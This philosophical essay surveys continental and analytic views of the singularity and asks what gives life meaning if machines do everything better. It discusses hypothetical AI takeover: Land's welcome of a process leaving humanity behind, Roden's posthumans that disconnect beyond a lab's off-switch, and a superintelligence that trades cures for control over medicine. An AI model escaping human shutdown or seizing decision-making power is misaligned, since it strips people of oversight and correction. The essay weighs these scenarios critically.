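Christian theology is only one source of the idea of the singularity. Steinhart (2012), in *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind*, adds the historian Henry Adams, who proposed a law of acceleration in 1904. He also includes the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought the universe was developing towards an "Omega Point", which the physicist Frank Tipler later identified with God. Steinhart describes uploading as a secular model of the resurrection of the body.

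Krüger (2021) concludes in *"The Singularity is near!"* that the singularity is more a cultural idea than a technological one. He notes that in a 1999 document, Yudkowsky called for sharply separating the singularity from religion and also discussed the deification of human beings.

Religious origins do not refute a forecast. Johannes Kepler saw the sun as an image of God the Father, which was part of why he looked for a force from it that moved the planets, and astronomers still use his laws of planetary motion. As Hui (2023) recounts in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, the German philosopher Karl Löwith claimed in 1949 that modern philosophies of history were Christian beliefs about the end of the world in secular form. Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, replied in the 1960s that this kind of account undermines the legitimacy of modern ideas and misses what is new in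 them. Good's argument supports Blumenberg, because it has no religious premise and researchers can try to measure whether machines that design machines would improve fast enough to cause an explosion.

The idea's origins matter more when someone claims that the singularity would be good. Kurzweil says that evolution moves towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, and that people have always described God as having these without limit. But evolution has also produced parasites such as tapeworms, so Kurzweil needs an argument that it moves in this direction. Readers used to thinking that history is heading for redemption may not notice this, so knowing where the idea came from is a good reason to ask for the argument.

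Steinhart, who is being deliberately provocative, suggests how believers could respond if the singularity never happens here. They could say that the law of progress governs a series of universes, each designed by a greater god (a big computer) than the last, and that ours is too primitive. He observes that this would make the singularity much harder to refute. It would also make the singularity irrelevant to anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence in this universe.

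### One loop or many?

Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong who first studied computer engineering, thinks that Hegel's philosophy and modern machines share an ancestry and a form, which he calls recursivity. He told Geert Lovink in *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* that a recursive process keeps returning to itself, but each loop is different because it takes in something new. A clock stops when a gear breaks, whereas a learning machine can use an error to improve. Hegel's spirit develops in much the same way, by encountering what seems foreign to it, finding reason there and coming back changed. The philosopher Gotthard Günther regarded cybernetics, the science of feedback that emerged in the 1940s, as the realisation of Hegel's logic.

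This worries Hui. Frisch (2022), in *Hegel and AGI*, a bachelor's thesis that compares several of these thinkers, reconstructs his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Hegel's reason develops by absorbing whatever is outside it, until nothing is left outside.
2. Learning machines are joining up into a global system that develops in the same way.
3. So the system will tend to absorb every other way of knowing and living, including those that might have corrected it.

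The result would be a singularity in which people no longer understood the world they lived in, because machines held the knowledge. Hui doesn't claim this is about to happen. In his essay on ChatGPT, he calls the singularity a myth, and a harmful one when people present it as the near future. He objects to the goal of a single technological future for everyone.

Hui proposes "cosmotechnics" instead, the idea that every culture's technology expresses its own understanding of morality and the cosmos. In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, he contrasts Western medicine, which treats the body as a mechanism, with traditional Chinese medicine, which tries to restore its harmony. He wants the world's technologies to diverge again, so that China, for example, might develop a different conception of progress and not just better versions of Silicon Valley's products. For human interests, this means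 we should ask whose idea of a good life the machines will serve, because a machine that gave everybody what a Californian engineer wants could do a lot of harm even if its makers meant well.

That is a useful warning, but the argument behind it is weak. A toddler learning to walk also goes out into the world, falls over and comes back changed, and nobody fears that she will absorb everything outside her. Whether a system takes over depends on its aims and its power, and the pattern of its learning is little evidence of either. Frisch also questions whether Hegel's system is closed in the way Hui claims, citing the philosopher Karen Ng, who reads Hegel's logic as open and life-affirming.

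Hui's proposal has its own problems. His interviewer, Nathan Gardels, remarked that the main products of Chinese cosmotechnics so far seem to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui answered that a better algorithm for China's social credit system would belong to the same worldwide technological culture that he wants to escape. This is fair, but it leaves him without a working example. An interviewer for Elaste objected that those who resist technological change fall behind. Hui holds that cultures move in different directions, so none is ahead. But a culture can still be vulnerable to another with stronger weapons, as China was when British gunboats arrived in 1840.

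Diversity could even make superintelligence more dangerous. Suppose that ten cultures each built one, and that each had an independent 5 per cent chance of killing everyone in the world. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

Ten machines would protect people from living under one culture's values, but would also create ten chances of a fatal mistake. Hui's proposal therefore makes more sense for technologies whose failures stay local, such as farming methods or schools.

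### Is the singularity a confusion?

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani draws a more hopeful conclusion from Hegel. In the second part of *What Is Philosophy?*, published by e-flux, he treats artificial general intelligence as a continuation of the way people have always used reason to examine and improve their own thinking. Once people understand what thinking consists of, they can ask whether something other than a human brain could do it, and use what they learn to think better.

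Negarestani explains this with an idea that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars found in Plato. A recipe specifies what you ought to do in given circumstances if you want to make a certain thing. In the craft of living well, the mind is both the cook and one of the ingredients. Someone who notices that he reasons badly when angry, and learns to wait a day before replying to letters, is following a small recipe of this kind. Negarestani thinks building an artificial mind is the same craft on a much larger scale. The result need not be a computer, since he also counts social systems as possible artificial forms of thought.

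He dismisses belief in the singularity as a "teleological faith". He thinks believers project today's technology into the future based on cultural myths and a few largely unrelated achievements. The objection that these achievements are unrelated is somewhat weaker now that a single system can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. According to Frisch, Negarestani thinks people fear replacement by machines because they mistake accidental features of the human mind, such as its biological body, for necessary ones. If being human means being able to reflect on yourself and change in response to reasons, a machine that could do this would be human.

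On this view, artificial minds would complete humanity, and the biological species would have no privileged place in it. That could be good for existing people, because Negarestani counts general welfare and freedom among the goods that reason aims at, and minds that respected reasons would presumably listen to ours. But he also says it is "not optional" for thought to make itself artificial. It's hard to see why this should bind anyone, since thought has no welfare of its own to weigh against that of the people who think. Valuing reason doesn't oblige people to manufacture more reasoners, just as loving children doesn't oblige them to have as many as possible.

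A more serious problem is that a machine could be extremely dangerous without having a mind in Negarestani's sense. Bostrom's paperclip maker plans superbly but never evaluates whether paperclips are worth making. Negarestani can deny that it is truly intelligent, much as Müller and Cannon do, but it would be just as dangerous. He may well have shown that a fully rational successor would be nothing to fear, but philosophy can't settle whether engineers would build one.

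### A wire between two brains

In *Hegel in a Wired Brain* (2020), the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek considers devices that would link brains directly to computers and to one another, so that people could share thoughts without words. He uses "singularity" for the shared awareness that might result, rather than for an intelligence explosion. The explosion could happen without this, but people who hoped to keep up with the machines by merging with them might well want such a link.

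Žižek combines Hegel with the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who held that a self forms around a lack. A small child has to ask for what she wants in words that other people invented, and what she gets is never quite what she meant. This gap keeps her wanting things and leaves her with an inner life that others can't simply read. Žižek applies this to the story of the Fall. On his account, nobody was there to enjoy paradise until the separation occurred, so Adam and Eve never had the completeness we imagine they lost. Philosophy Portal's *Technological Singularity as Idea* (2025) summarises his objection to the wired brain as an attempt to close the gap that causes desire.

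A man writing a love letter crosses out a sentence because it sounds false, tries another, and discovers as he writes that he is more serious than he had thought. If he could send his whole state of mind to the woman he loves, she would receive his tenderness along with his boredom, his doubts and a tune stuck in his head. She would know more about him, but he would never have had to decide what to say. If Žižek is right, a complete link between minds could end humanity as we know it without killing anyone. A hedonist might not mind, but a desire theorist should, because the link would remove people's desires instead of satisfying them.

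Žižek's argument is weakest where it assumes that a direct link between minds would abolish the distance between them. Two people who watch the same film can still disagree about it, because each fits it into a different life. People who shared an experience through a brain link would probably disagree too. Brain implants have also begun to help paralysed people produce speech, and a patient who can't tell her nurse that she is in pain doesn't benefit from the gap between her mind and the world. Žižek can reasonably reply that such an implant gives her words, whereas he is concerned with a link meant to make words unnecessary. His warning is then narrower but still useful, because people who merge their minds would have an interest in being able to keep some things to themselves.

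### Money that makes more money

Hui, Negarestani and Žižek all want something of the human subject to survive. The British philosopher Nick Land doesn't. He starts from Karl Marx's formula for capital:

$$M\rightarrow C\rightarrow M'$$

M is a sum of money, C is the goods it buys, and M′ is the larger sum the owner gets by selling those goods or what they produce. A shoemaker who sells shoes to buy bread can stop when he has eaten. An investor starts and ends with money, so his only reason to invest is to end with more, and no amount is enough. Profits pay for better machines, which bring in more profits.

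Land claims that this loop and machine intelligence are one process, which uses people as components until it can make better ones. Frisch quotes Land's prediction that thinking will advance through "a becoming inhuman of cognition" as it moves from human heads into technology. In *Meltdown* (1994), Land wrote that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He doesn't want anyone to prevent this. He thinks the process has no regard for human purposes and that we are wrong to suppose it should.

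Much of this resembles Kulveit and colleagues' account of an economy that gradually stops serving people. They see that outcome as a disaster to avoid, while Land welcomes it. His view is as bad as it could be for human interests, since in it the singularity ends humanity and only humans have a reason to regret that.

Land also argues against the orthogonality thesis in a 2013 blog post, *Against Orthogonality*. He claims that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating something useful as a means, and concludes that a superintelligence would want more intelligence, not paperclips. He is right that many of our goals began as means. Our ancestors liked sweet things because sugar kept them alive. But people now put calorie-free sweeteners in their coffee, so the goal has persisted even where it no longer serves its original purpose, as Bostrom's thesis allows.

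The main problem for Land is that even if his prediction is correct, it doesn't follow that we should support the future he predicts. A woman who learns that her cancer is incurable has no reason to want it to spread. His prediction is also doubtful. Capital moves through people's decisions, and people have sometimes stopped it from going where the profits were. The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, while merchants were still making money from it. Philosophy Portal makes a similar objection from Žižek's side, that Land is too optimistic in thinking the future is already determined. Land could reply that people will become less able to interrupt the loop as machines take over their roles in it, but if that's true, it's a reason to interrupt the loop soon.

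### Beings that nobody can judge in advance

Land is confident about what is coming, but the philosopher David Roden thinks that if posthumans are possible, we may be unable to say much about them until they exist. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2012) and the book *Posthuman Life* (2014), he defines posthumans by their independence from what he calls the wide human, rather than by a special property such as great intelligence. The wide human is a system that includes people and their tools, languages, institutions and domestic animals. A crane belongs to this system because it does its job only as part of human activities. A posthuman is something that came from the system through technological change and can now live and act outside it. A network of machines would have disconnected in Roden's sense if it began to maintain itself and pursue its own aims without needing people.

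This definition leaves open what posthumans would be like. One could object that any mind must have something in common with ours, since it would need reasons for what it does, and we could in principle understand them. Negarestani's view implies something like this. Roden answers that we don't know our own minds well enough to say what every mind must share. For example, people can distinguish two very similar reds side by side but can't tell later which one they are looking at. If our experience has features we can't grasp even while having it, reflecting on it is a poor way to determine what other minds must be like.

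He draws a surprising ethical conclusion, which goes roughly like this:

1. Our technology might one day produce posthumans.
2. So we have an interest in knowing what they would be like and whether their existence would be good.
3. We can't find out until there are some.
4. So we have an interest in making posthumans, or in becoming them.

This claim is more modest than it sounds, because other considerations can outweigh an interest. For example, you may have an interest in knowing what an unfamiliar mushroom tastes like.

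Knowledge also helps with a decision only if you can still change your mind. Suppose that posthumans are equally likely to make the world better by ten units or worse by ten. If people could make a few, look at the results and undo a mistake, the experiment would be worth five units on average, because they would gain ten half the time and lose nothing the other half. If they couldn't undo it, the average would be zero. Roden's definition suggests that they couldn't, since a posthuman no longer depends on the human system. A new kind of machine isn't yet posthuman while its laboratory can still switch it off, and once it has disconnected, people can no longer undo the experiment.

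So on an impersonal view, ignorance by itself favours neither making posthumans nor refraining from making them. The even odds in the example are also a guess, and someone who knew nothing about posthuman lives could not justify them.

Human interests are different, because we can judge what posthumans might do to us without understanding them. A trout doesn't know why people fish, but being caught is still bad for it. We know fairly well what humans need, including food, breathable air, a narrow range of temperatures and some say in what happens to them. Beings with unknown purposes and no use for people might provide these things, but we have no particular reason to expect them to. If they didn't, we couldn't reverse the decision. That favours refraining, at least until somebody has better evidence.

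Bostrom would point out that people die while they wait. That is a strong reason to want powerful medical technology soon, but not a reason to make posthumans. On Roden's definition, a machine that cured Alzheimer's disease would belong to the human system, just as a crane does, if doctors directed it and could still turn it off.

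## How do the analytic and continental approaches differ, and can each use the other?

Roden is hard to place because he writes about the limits of the human, a favourite continental theme, but argues from definitions and facts about colour perception, as an analytic philosopher might. The labels "analytic" and "continental" don't describe where people come from. Land is British, Hui comes from Hong Kong, and Bostrom, whose papers are models of the analytic style, grew up in Sweden. Philosophers disagree about how much else the labels describe.

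### Where the labels come from

Tzuchien Tho, in *Analytic vs Continental Philosophy*, compares continental philosophy to chop suey, a "Chinese" dish that exists only as an American creation. On his account, the divide opened inside English-speaking philosophy. Philosophers around the Vienna Circle hoped to use the new mathematical logic to get rid of false problems. Political upheaval in Europe moved their programme to Britain, where it revived John Locke's idea that a philosopher should be an "underlabourer" to the sciences. "Continental" became the name for the opposite ambition of building a system that gave every science its place.

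The philosopher Robert Hanna, in *The Analytic-Continental Divide, and How to Transcend It*, puts the real break later, after 1945, and blames politics. The mood was still friendly in 1929, when Heidegger and Ernst Cassirer debated the meaning of Kant's philosophy at Davos. Rudolf Carnap, soon to be a leading figure of the Vienna Circle's movement, also attended. After the war, Heidegger and the leading French phenomenologists were suspect in Britain and America, because he had supported the Nazis and they were on the radical left. Philosophers also quarrelled over the authority of the exact sciences, and the two camps competed for the same university posts. The label "continental philosophy" became common in its present sense only around 1980.

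Hanna is a partisan who calls analytic philosophy "a bad thing". Even if his history is right, the difference between the two approaches could be real, since two groups who stop reading each other for political reasons will soon think differently. But he exaggerates how much analytic philosophers agree on when he says they are basically committed to the view that thinking is computation. He reports that roughly 80 per cent of the philosophers who responded to large surveys in 2009 and 2020 identified as analytic. Yet in 2020 two-thirds of those who answered a question about Searle's Chinese room, in which a man produces Chinese sentences by following rules, said that the room doesn't understand Chinese. The 80 per cent figure also doesn't represent philosophers worldwide, because outside the English-speaking countries the 2020 survey covered only those who publish in English.

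Hanna concludes that philosophers can overcome the divide only by leaving the universities. The singularity debate is a partial test of this, because for decades after Good's article it took place mostly on internet forums and in popular books. Chalmers, for example, first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. Continental philosophers played little part in the debate outside the universities either, though the test isn't quite fair because many forum users were programmers.

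### Four differences

Chalmers defines his terms and states his premises before he argues from them, while continental philosophers are more likely to question the terms first. According to the National Humanities Center's *Contemplating Singularity* (2009), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles accepts that humans and machines may someday interpenetrate, but rejects as unproven the claim that the universe is fundamentally digital. That is a good objection to Kurzweil, who relies on the claim, but a much weaker one to Chalmers, who needs only the premise that a machine could do what a brain does.

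The traditions also approach interests differently. An analytic philosopher usually begins with a person who has interests and asks which outcome would serve them. Anders would first ask how she came to have her desires, and whether she learnt them by comparing herself with a machine. Desire theorists can allow for this by counting only the desires she would keep if she knew where they came from, though a continental philosopher may doubt that she would keep any.

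Bostrom thinks people should assign probabilities to future events, because refusing to do so hides their uncertainty without reducing it. Continental philosophers tend to treat a forecast as a present act that directs money and attention whether or not it comes true. Both views can be right, since a forecast can be accurate and also useful to the person who makes it.

The last difference is over what counts as an answer. In the analytic tradition, a good answer is a conditional verdict, such as "yes, if the risk is below a fifth". In the continental tradition, an inquiry can also succeed by changing the question. For example, a woman who asks a friend whether to have an operation might realise, as they talk, that she has only been considering it to please her daughter. She still has a decision to make, but it is no longer the one she asked about.

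These are tendencies with plenty of exceptions. Parfit, an analytic philosopher, tried to change the question when he argued that survival isn't what matters.

### An offer to end disease

Suppose a superintelligence offers to end disease in a country within ten years. In return, people must leave medicine and most decisions about health to it.

An analytic philosopher would first ask whether the machine will keep its word, and whether people could end the arrangement if they came to regret it. She would then compare the two futures. If a man has 40 years left but would have 80 under the offer, and losing his say over his own health makes each year worse by a fraction d, he gains if

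$$80(1-d)>40$$

So he should accept unless the loss of control would spoil at least half the value of his life. The method shows him what he would have to believe in order to refuse, but it has a weakness, because a long enough life will outweigh almost any loss expressed as a percentage. If the machine offered 1,400 years, he should refuse only if the loss would spoil more than 97 per cent of the value of each year.

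She would also notice that the offer makes control a condition of ending disease, though the two could be separate. A machine that knew how to cure cancer could publish the cure. If it insists on control, it may want control for some other purpose, which would be alarming. Or it may be unable to end disease without governing how people live, in which case "decisions about health" would include what they drink, whether they work nights and how late they have children.

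A continental philosopher would probably start with the word "disease" and ask who decides what it covers. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A machine given the same task in 1960 might have tried to eliminate homosexuality, and its makers might have called the result a success. Some deaf people see themselves as part of a community with its own language and don't want a cure. Whoever takes over medicine also gains the power to decide which people need correcting, and the inequality above leaves that power out.

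She would also ask what the arrangement would do to people over time. After forty years there might be no doctors able to disagree with the machine, and most patients would never have made a serious medical decision. They might well tell a pollster they were satisfied, and a desire theorist who looked only at their present wishes would find nothing wrong.

But the continental philosopher could say all this and still have no advice for the parents of a boy with leukaemia. His illness is a disease on any sensible definition, and he may not live long enough for a history of the concept to help him. The analytic philosopher is more likely to consider him, because she counts each year of delay as a harm when she compares the options. But she is likely to miss that she took the words "disease" and "health" from the machine's own offer. Her method allows her to question them, but she can't start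 calculating until she has defined them, so she has a reason to define them quickly.

Analytic and continental philosophers could draft a counter-offer together. People would accept the cures, but they would keep the power to say what counts as a disease, go on training doctors, and review the arrangement every few years. If the machine refused, people would learn something about its aims. But if the machine was the only way to save the boy, his parents would still have a strong reason to accept the original terms. Philosophers of medicine already combine the two traditions. Tho gives the example of Havi Carel, in whose field analytic and continental sources "sit side-by-side as tools".

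### Twenty-six replies to Chalmers

The largest philosophical debate about the singularity appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. Awret, the guest editor, planned it with Chalmers. They sought replies to Chalmers's article from philosophers, scientists, futurists and science-fiction writers, and received enough to fill two special issues.

Chalmers counts 26 contributions. Their 28 authors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, two writers and a researcher at the Singularity Institute. The other eight each came from a different field, including economics, physics and psychiatry. Chalmers sorts 25 of the contributions by their view of a singularity, leaving out the one by the philosopher Richard Brown, which was about consciousness. Four held that a singularity was likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected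 the idea. Selmer Bringsjord was the only one of the nine philosophers to reject it.

All nine work broadly in the analytic tradition. Arkady Plotnitsky, from cultural studies, was the contributor closest to continental philosophy, but he argued on Chalmers's terms. He objected to the first premise on the grounds that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. The symposium contained hardly any continental criticism of Chalmers's argument, so it can't show how well the argument survives such criticism. It also contained little about whether a singularity would be good for anyone. About twelve contributions were mainly about whether AI or a singularity would happen, three were about how to handle a singularity, and three were about what it would be like.

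Chalmers had hoped that sceptics would say which premise they rejected. He reports that three of the seven did, and that the other four expressed their doubts "without really engaging these arguments". It is reasonable to ask critics to find the faulty step, but this standard discounts the objection that the premises are about the wrong thing, which some of those four may have had in mind.

### Can engineers build in a body and a culture?

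Three of the four thought that intelligence involves more than processing information. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield emphasised understanding, the cybernetician Francis Heylighen embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't equate intelligence with information processing. If intelligence is understanding, he argues, people can build machines that understand, and those machines can build others that understand more. He says of bodies and culture that "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put the machine in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. In his reply to Plotnitsky, he allows about two centuries for reproducing the brain and says, "Throw in another century for embodiment and environmental interactions."

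This is a good answer if the critics meant that a machine without these things could never match people. AI systems have since acquired a good deal of culture from training on human writing. They have no bodies, yet some of them now write software and prove theorems. This suggests that Nunn was right that culture matters, that Chalmers was right that engineers could supply it, and that bodies matter less than Heylighen thought, at least for this kind of work.

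Heylighen also argues, in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a network of humans, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain. If so, no separate machine will leave people behind, because people will be part of whatever becomes superintelligent. Giving a machine a body doesn't answer this argument. Chalmers's better reply is that the other intelligent systems around the machine could be machines too. This casts doubt on Heylighen's claim that the network must include humans, but it leaves open whether a network that did include them would continue to need them, and human interests may depend on that.

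It also isn't clear what it means to build in a culture. Engineers can supply culture if it is something people know, but if it is something people belong to, a machine might have a perfect command of it and still be an outsider. Such a machine could know everything ever written about mourning and comfort a widow better than her neighbours do, but the neighbours knew her husband and will one day be mourned themselves. Chalmers doesn't need the second sense of culture, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. His answer therefore meets the objection as a forecast of what machines can do, but doesn't address it as a claim about what makes human life worth protecting. Critics who stated their objection as a forecast are partly responsible for this mismatch.

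Chalmers's answer also conflicts with his advice to test new machines in sealed worlds that contain no information about humans, because engineers can't build our culture into a machine while withholding that information. According to Awret, Heylighen adds that confining an AI to a virtual environment would greatly reduce its abilities. Developers may therefore have to choose between a machine that understands people and one they can test safely.

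### Two cases that cross the line

Shanahan is an AI researcher, but his contribution to the symposium starts from a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein: "If a lion could talk we would not understand him." Wittgenstein meant that understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes a creature's biology, values and culture. Shanahan thinks that a superhuman AI would be harder to understand than the lion. He complains that the benevolent and psychopathic machines of fiction both owe a great deal to the values of modern Western society. A continental philosopher could have made the same complaint, and Shanahan mentions Heidegger and Jacques Derrida as possible allies.

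He then argues in a more analytic way, by sorting minds into stages. An infant can't tell how things seem from how they are, whereas a rational creature can, and so can investigate the world and realise that it may be wrong. A reflective creature wonders, as Descartes did, whether everything might be an illusion, and gets stuck on questions about what the self is. A post-reflective mind would have worked through these questions and no longer feel drawn to them, as is supposed to happen to a student of Zen. Shanahan suspects that this is the only path to a better kind of mind than ours, because sophisticated thinking may require a particular way of coordinating many processes at once.

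That claim seems overconfident, given the earlier warning that we might not understand a lion. We couldn't infer much about what a mind would find puzzling from a constraint on how it coordinates its processes. Shanahan is closer to Chalmers on bodies, since he thinks a virtual body in a detailed simulation would arguably be enough.

The second case is a quarrel between Bostrom and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who isn't in the continental camp but makes some complaints that would fit there. Micaela Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, compares the kinds of story the two men tell, as a literary critic would. Bostrom thinks a disaster deserves study if it is possible, while Floridi thinks it has to be plausible and calls superintelligence "a mere logical possibility". Bostrom describes a machine that might overtake humanity within hours and then strike without warning.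 Floridi is more concerned with harm that is already happening, and complains that people who worry about superintelligence write as if most of humanity didn't live in misery. Simeone compares this ongoing harm with what the environmental writer Rob Nixon calls "slow violence", damage so gradual and scattered that hardly anyone regards it as violence.

Her comparison explains why the sudden disaster gets more attention, but it can't show which danger is greater. Floridi argues against an explosion on the grounds that growth curves often flatten into an S shape, but a curve can flatten far above human ability. His phrase "mere logical possibility" also looks less apt now that economists are trying to measure how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration. A disaster could also be slow and still come from superintelligence, the source that Bostrom fears. Kulveit and colleagues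 describe this kind of slow violence, in which very capable machines gradually leave people with no influence.

Floridi also calls talk of an intelligence explosion an irresponsible distraction. Chalmers faced a similar charge in the symposium. Daniel Dennett thought that our dependence on the internet mattered more, and the AI researcher Drew McDermott said the same of environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied that one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant. He thought that if there were even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave millions free to think about the environment. This is a good defence of a small research field, but it works less well for newspapers and parliaments, which can deal with only a few subjects at a time.

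### Where they cannot both be right

Analytic philosophers could borrow the continental habit of asking where their terms and options came from before putting numbers on them. This takes little effort, and with the offer to end disease it reveals something the calculation leaves out. Continental philosophers could learn from analytic ones to say what would show them to be wrong. Hui's warning about systems that absorb everything outside them, for example, would be more useful if he said which systems do this and which don't. Tho also describes more ambitious projects, such as Robert Brandom's translation of Hegel into analytic terms, and Negarestani's use of Sellars is similar.

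Some disagreements would remain however much the two approaches borrowed from each other. Bostrom's calculations assume that the length and quality of a life can be measured on the same scale. A follower of Heidegger would say that measuring a whole life this way is already part of the harm. People do make such comparisons, for instance when they go into hospital and let others decide when they eat and sleep. But they usually expect to go home within a week or two, so their choice is poor evidence of what they would accept permanently. Many analytic philosophers also doubt that everything valuable can be measured on one scale, so one can disagree with Bostrom about this without following Heidegger.

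They also disagree about whether people have any interests that their society didn't give them. If every interest is a product of history, it is hard to say what would be wrong with a machine that gave people new ones. Critics of manipulation therefore need to appeal to some interests that the manipulator didn't create. The boy with leukaemia has such an interest in surviving, because dying at nine would be bad for him in any century and under any understanding of technology. But hardly anyone wished to become posthuman until other people described the possibility, and someone who has that wish now would do well to ask where it came from before letting a machine fulfil it.

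## What could make a human life meaningful if machines did everything better?

Suppose none of the disasters described so far happens. People survive, the machines do what people want, everyone has a fair share of the wealth, and nobody has to merge with a machine to keep up. Some people think such a life would still lack something important. A character in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the modern use of the word "robot", has this worry. As Lederman recounts in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2026), the manager of a robot factory promises that in ten years everybody will be free from poverty and worry. His engineer, Alquist, replies that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness".

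Alquist could accept that people will be happy and still think that their lives will have less meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, meaning is a different good from happiness or moral rightness. A man who spends forty contented years in a deckchair may wrong nobody, yet one can doubt that his life has much meaning. Deciphering a dead language for forty years may make a woman's life very meaningful even if she doesn't enjoy it much.

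### What each theory predicts

Some philosophers think that meaning depends on God or a soul, and superintelligent machines presumably wouldn't affect that kind of meaning. Others think that a life can be meaningful in a purely physical world. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) gives Mother Teresa, Einstein and the saxophonist John Coltrane as examples. In a world with superintelligent machines, Mother Teresa would find no destitute people to look after, and a machine would work out relativity before Einstein could. Coltrane could still play, even if a machine played better.

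Subjectivists hold that a life is meaningful if the person living it cares about what they are doing. The philosopher Richard Taylor (1970) imagined that the gods who condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever also gave him a craving to roll stones. Taylor thought this craving would give Sisyphus's life a kind of meaning. If subjectivists are right, superintelligence hardly threatens meaning, since a machine that could alter desires could make anyone crave whatever activity was available. The ease of supplying meaning this way is some reason to doubt subjectivism.

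Objectivists hold that some things are worth doing or loving regardless of how anyone feels about them, and that a meaningful life has to be connected to such things. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, applies Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning. According to that theory, people need to care about what is good and also bring some of it about, which they can't do if machines make all their efforts redundant.

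The answer depends on what we compare a person's efforts with. Suppose a surgeon saves 950 of every 1,000 patients and a machine would save 990. She saves 950 more lives than if nobody operated, but 40 fewer than the machine would. The first comparison seems the natural one for judging meaning, because a surgeon today doesn't think her work is pointless just because a colleague could have covered her shift. But once the machine is available, she would have no right to operate, even though her work could be as valuable as ever by the first comparison.

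Susan Wolf combines the two approaches. In the bibliography to Wolf (1998), *Life, meaning of*, she summarises her view that meaning arises from "active and subjectively fulfilling engagement in projects of objective worth". Sisyphus falls short on this view even with his craving, because the stone isn't worth rolling. A doctor who saves lives but is bored by it also falls short. In a world of superintelligent machines, the possibility of a meaningful life would depend on whether a project can keep its worth when nobody needs the result. Trying to cure a disease that no longer exists would be worthless, but learning a Bach suite on the cello arguably would not, since nobody needed another performance of it in the first place.

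### Losing the job and losing the point

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. He distinguishes a stage of shallow redundancy, in which machines do practically all paid work, from one of deep redundancy, in which they can also do almost everything else better than people can, including what people do to improve themselves.

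Hammerton reports that Bostrom considers the first problem relatively superficial. People would need a culture that taught them to use leisure well, through art, sport, conversation, nature and spiritual life, and Bostrom finds historical precedents for one. Lederman adds that pessimists forget how bad most work is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about leaving his job to cycle to Tibet and read philosophy, and many overworked young Chinese people agreed.

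Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that there are other, perhaps better, sources of meaning, but argues that people can't simply exchange one for another, because what is meaningful to them depends on the history of their lives. Gardening may be just as meaningful for people in general, but that doesn't help a fifty-year-old translator who has spent her life on Hungarian poetry. Scripter worries about a period in which AI destroys such sources of meaning quickly and for many people at once, while others still have jobs.

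He seems right about the translator, who resembles people alive today more than the inhabitants of Bostrom's utopia do. Her grandchildren would grow up with different attachments, so her loss doesn't show that their lives would lack meaning. But it does mean that the first generation could suffer in the shift to a leisure culture that mainly benefits the next.

Deep redundancy is stranger because people would no longer need to exercise to stay fit or study to learn. Tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, and a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains. The writer Chace says gardening and collecting antiques might also come to feel pointless. Bostrom compares the things people must do to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together, and wonders whether anything would give human lives a shape if these necessities disappeared.

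Learning might outlast most other activities. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom said that to install knowledge directly, a machine would have to read millions or even trillions of connections between brain cells, interpret what they encode, and change them without damaging what was already there or altering the person's character too much. Until a mature superintelligence could do this, people who wanted to know something would have to read and think about it.

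### From pleasure to promises

According to The Independent, Bostrom proposes what he calls "five rings of defence" against futility. He explained most of them in *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. He says pleasure may be intellectually uninteresting but might also be the most important thing of all. He then adds what he calls experience texture, so that people take pleasure in something worth attending to, such as beauty or a difficult truth.

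This still leaves people with nothing to do, so the next remedy is artificial purpose. A golfer sets herself the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes using only a club. In utopia, people could likewise adopt goals that ruled out help from machines. Some purposes would also come from other people. If Anna wants Ben's wishes to come true, and Ben wishes that she would do a certain thing herself, no machine can do it for her. Guests at a wedding want the bride's brother to have written his own speech, and a religious community wouldn't be continuing its tradition if robots performed the rituals.

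Finally, Bostrom thinks there may be many "quiet values" that people overlook because pain and injustice take up their attention, just as the stars are invisible in daylight. Once the urgent problems were gone, people might give more weight to honouring their ancestors, say, or to the aesthetic shape of their lives.

*Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds some of this gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbed Everest, which would give the climber someone to save from sadness. The reviewer also has doubts about religion as a source of meaning. If superintelligent people worked out which religion was true, going to church might become like doing taxes, and if none was true, religious rituals might lose their point.

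The pledge is a gimmick because nobody would make it except to give the climber a purpose. The wedding speech isn't, because the bride would want her brother to write it even if he had plenty of other things to do. This suggests testing purposes that come from other people by asking whether those people would want the thing even if nobody were short of a purpose. Many ordinary wishes pass this test, such as a grandmother's wish for her grandson to visit, since she isn't trying to keep him busy.

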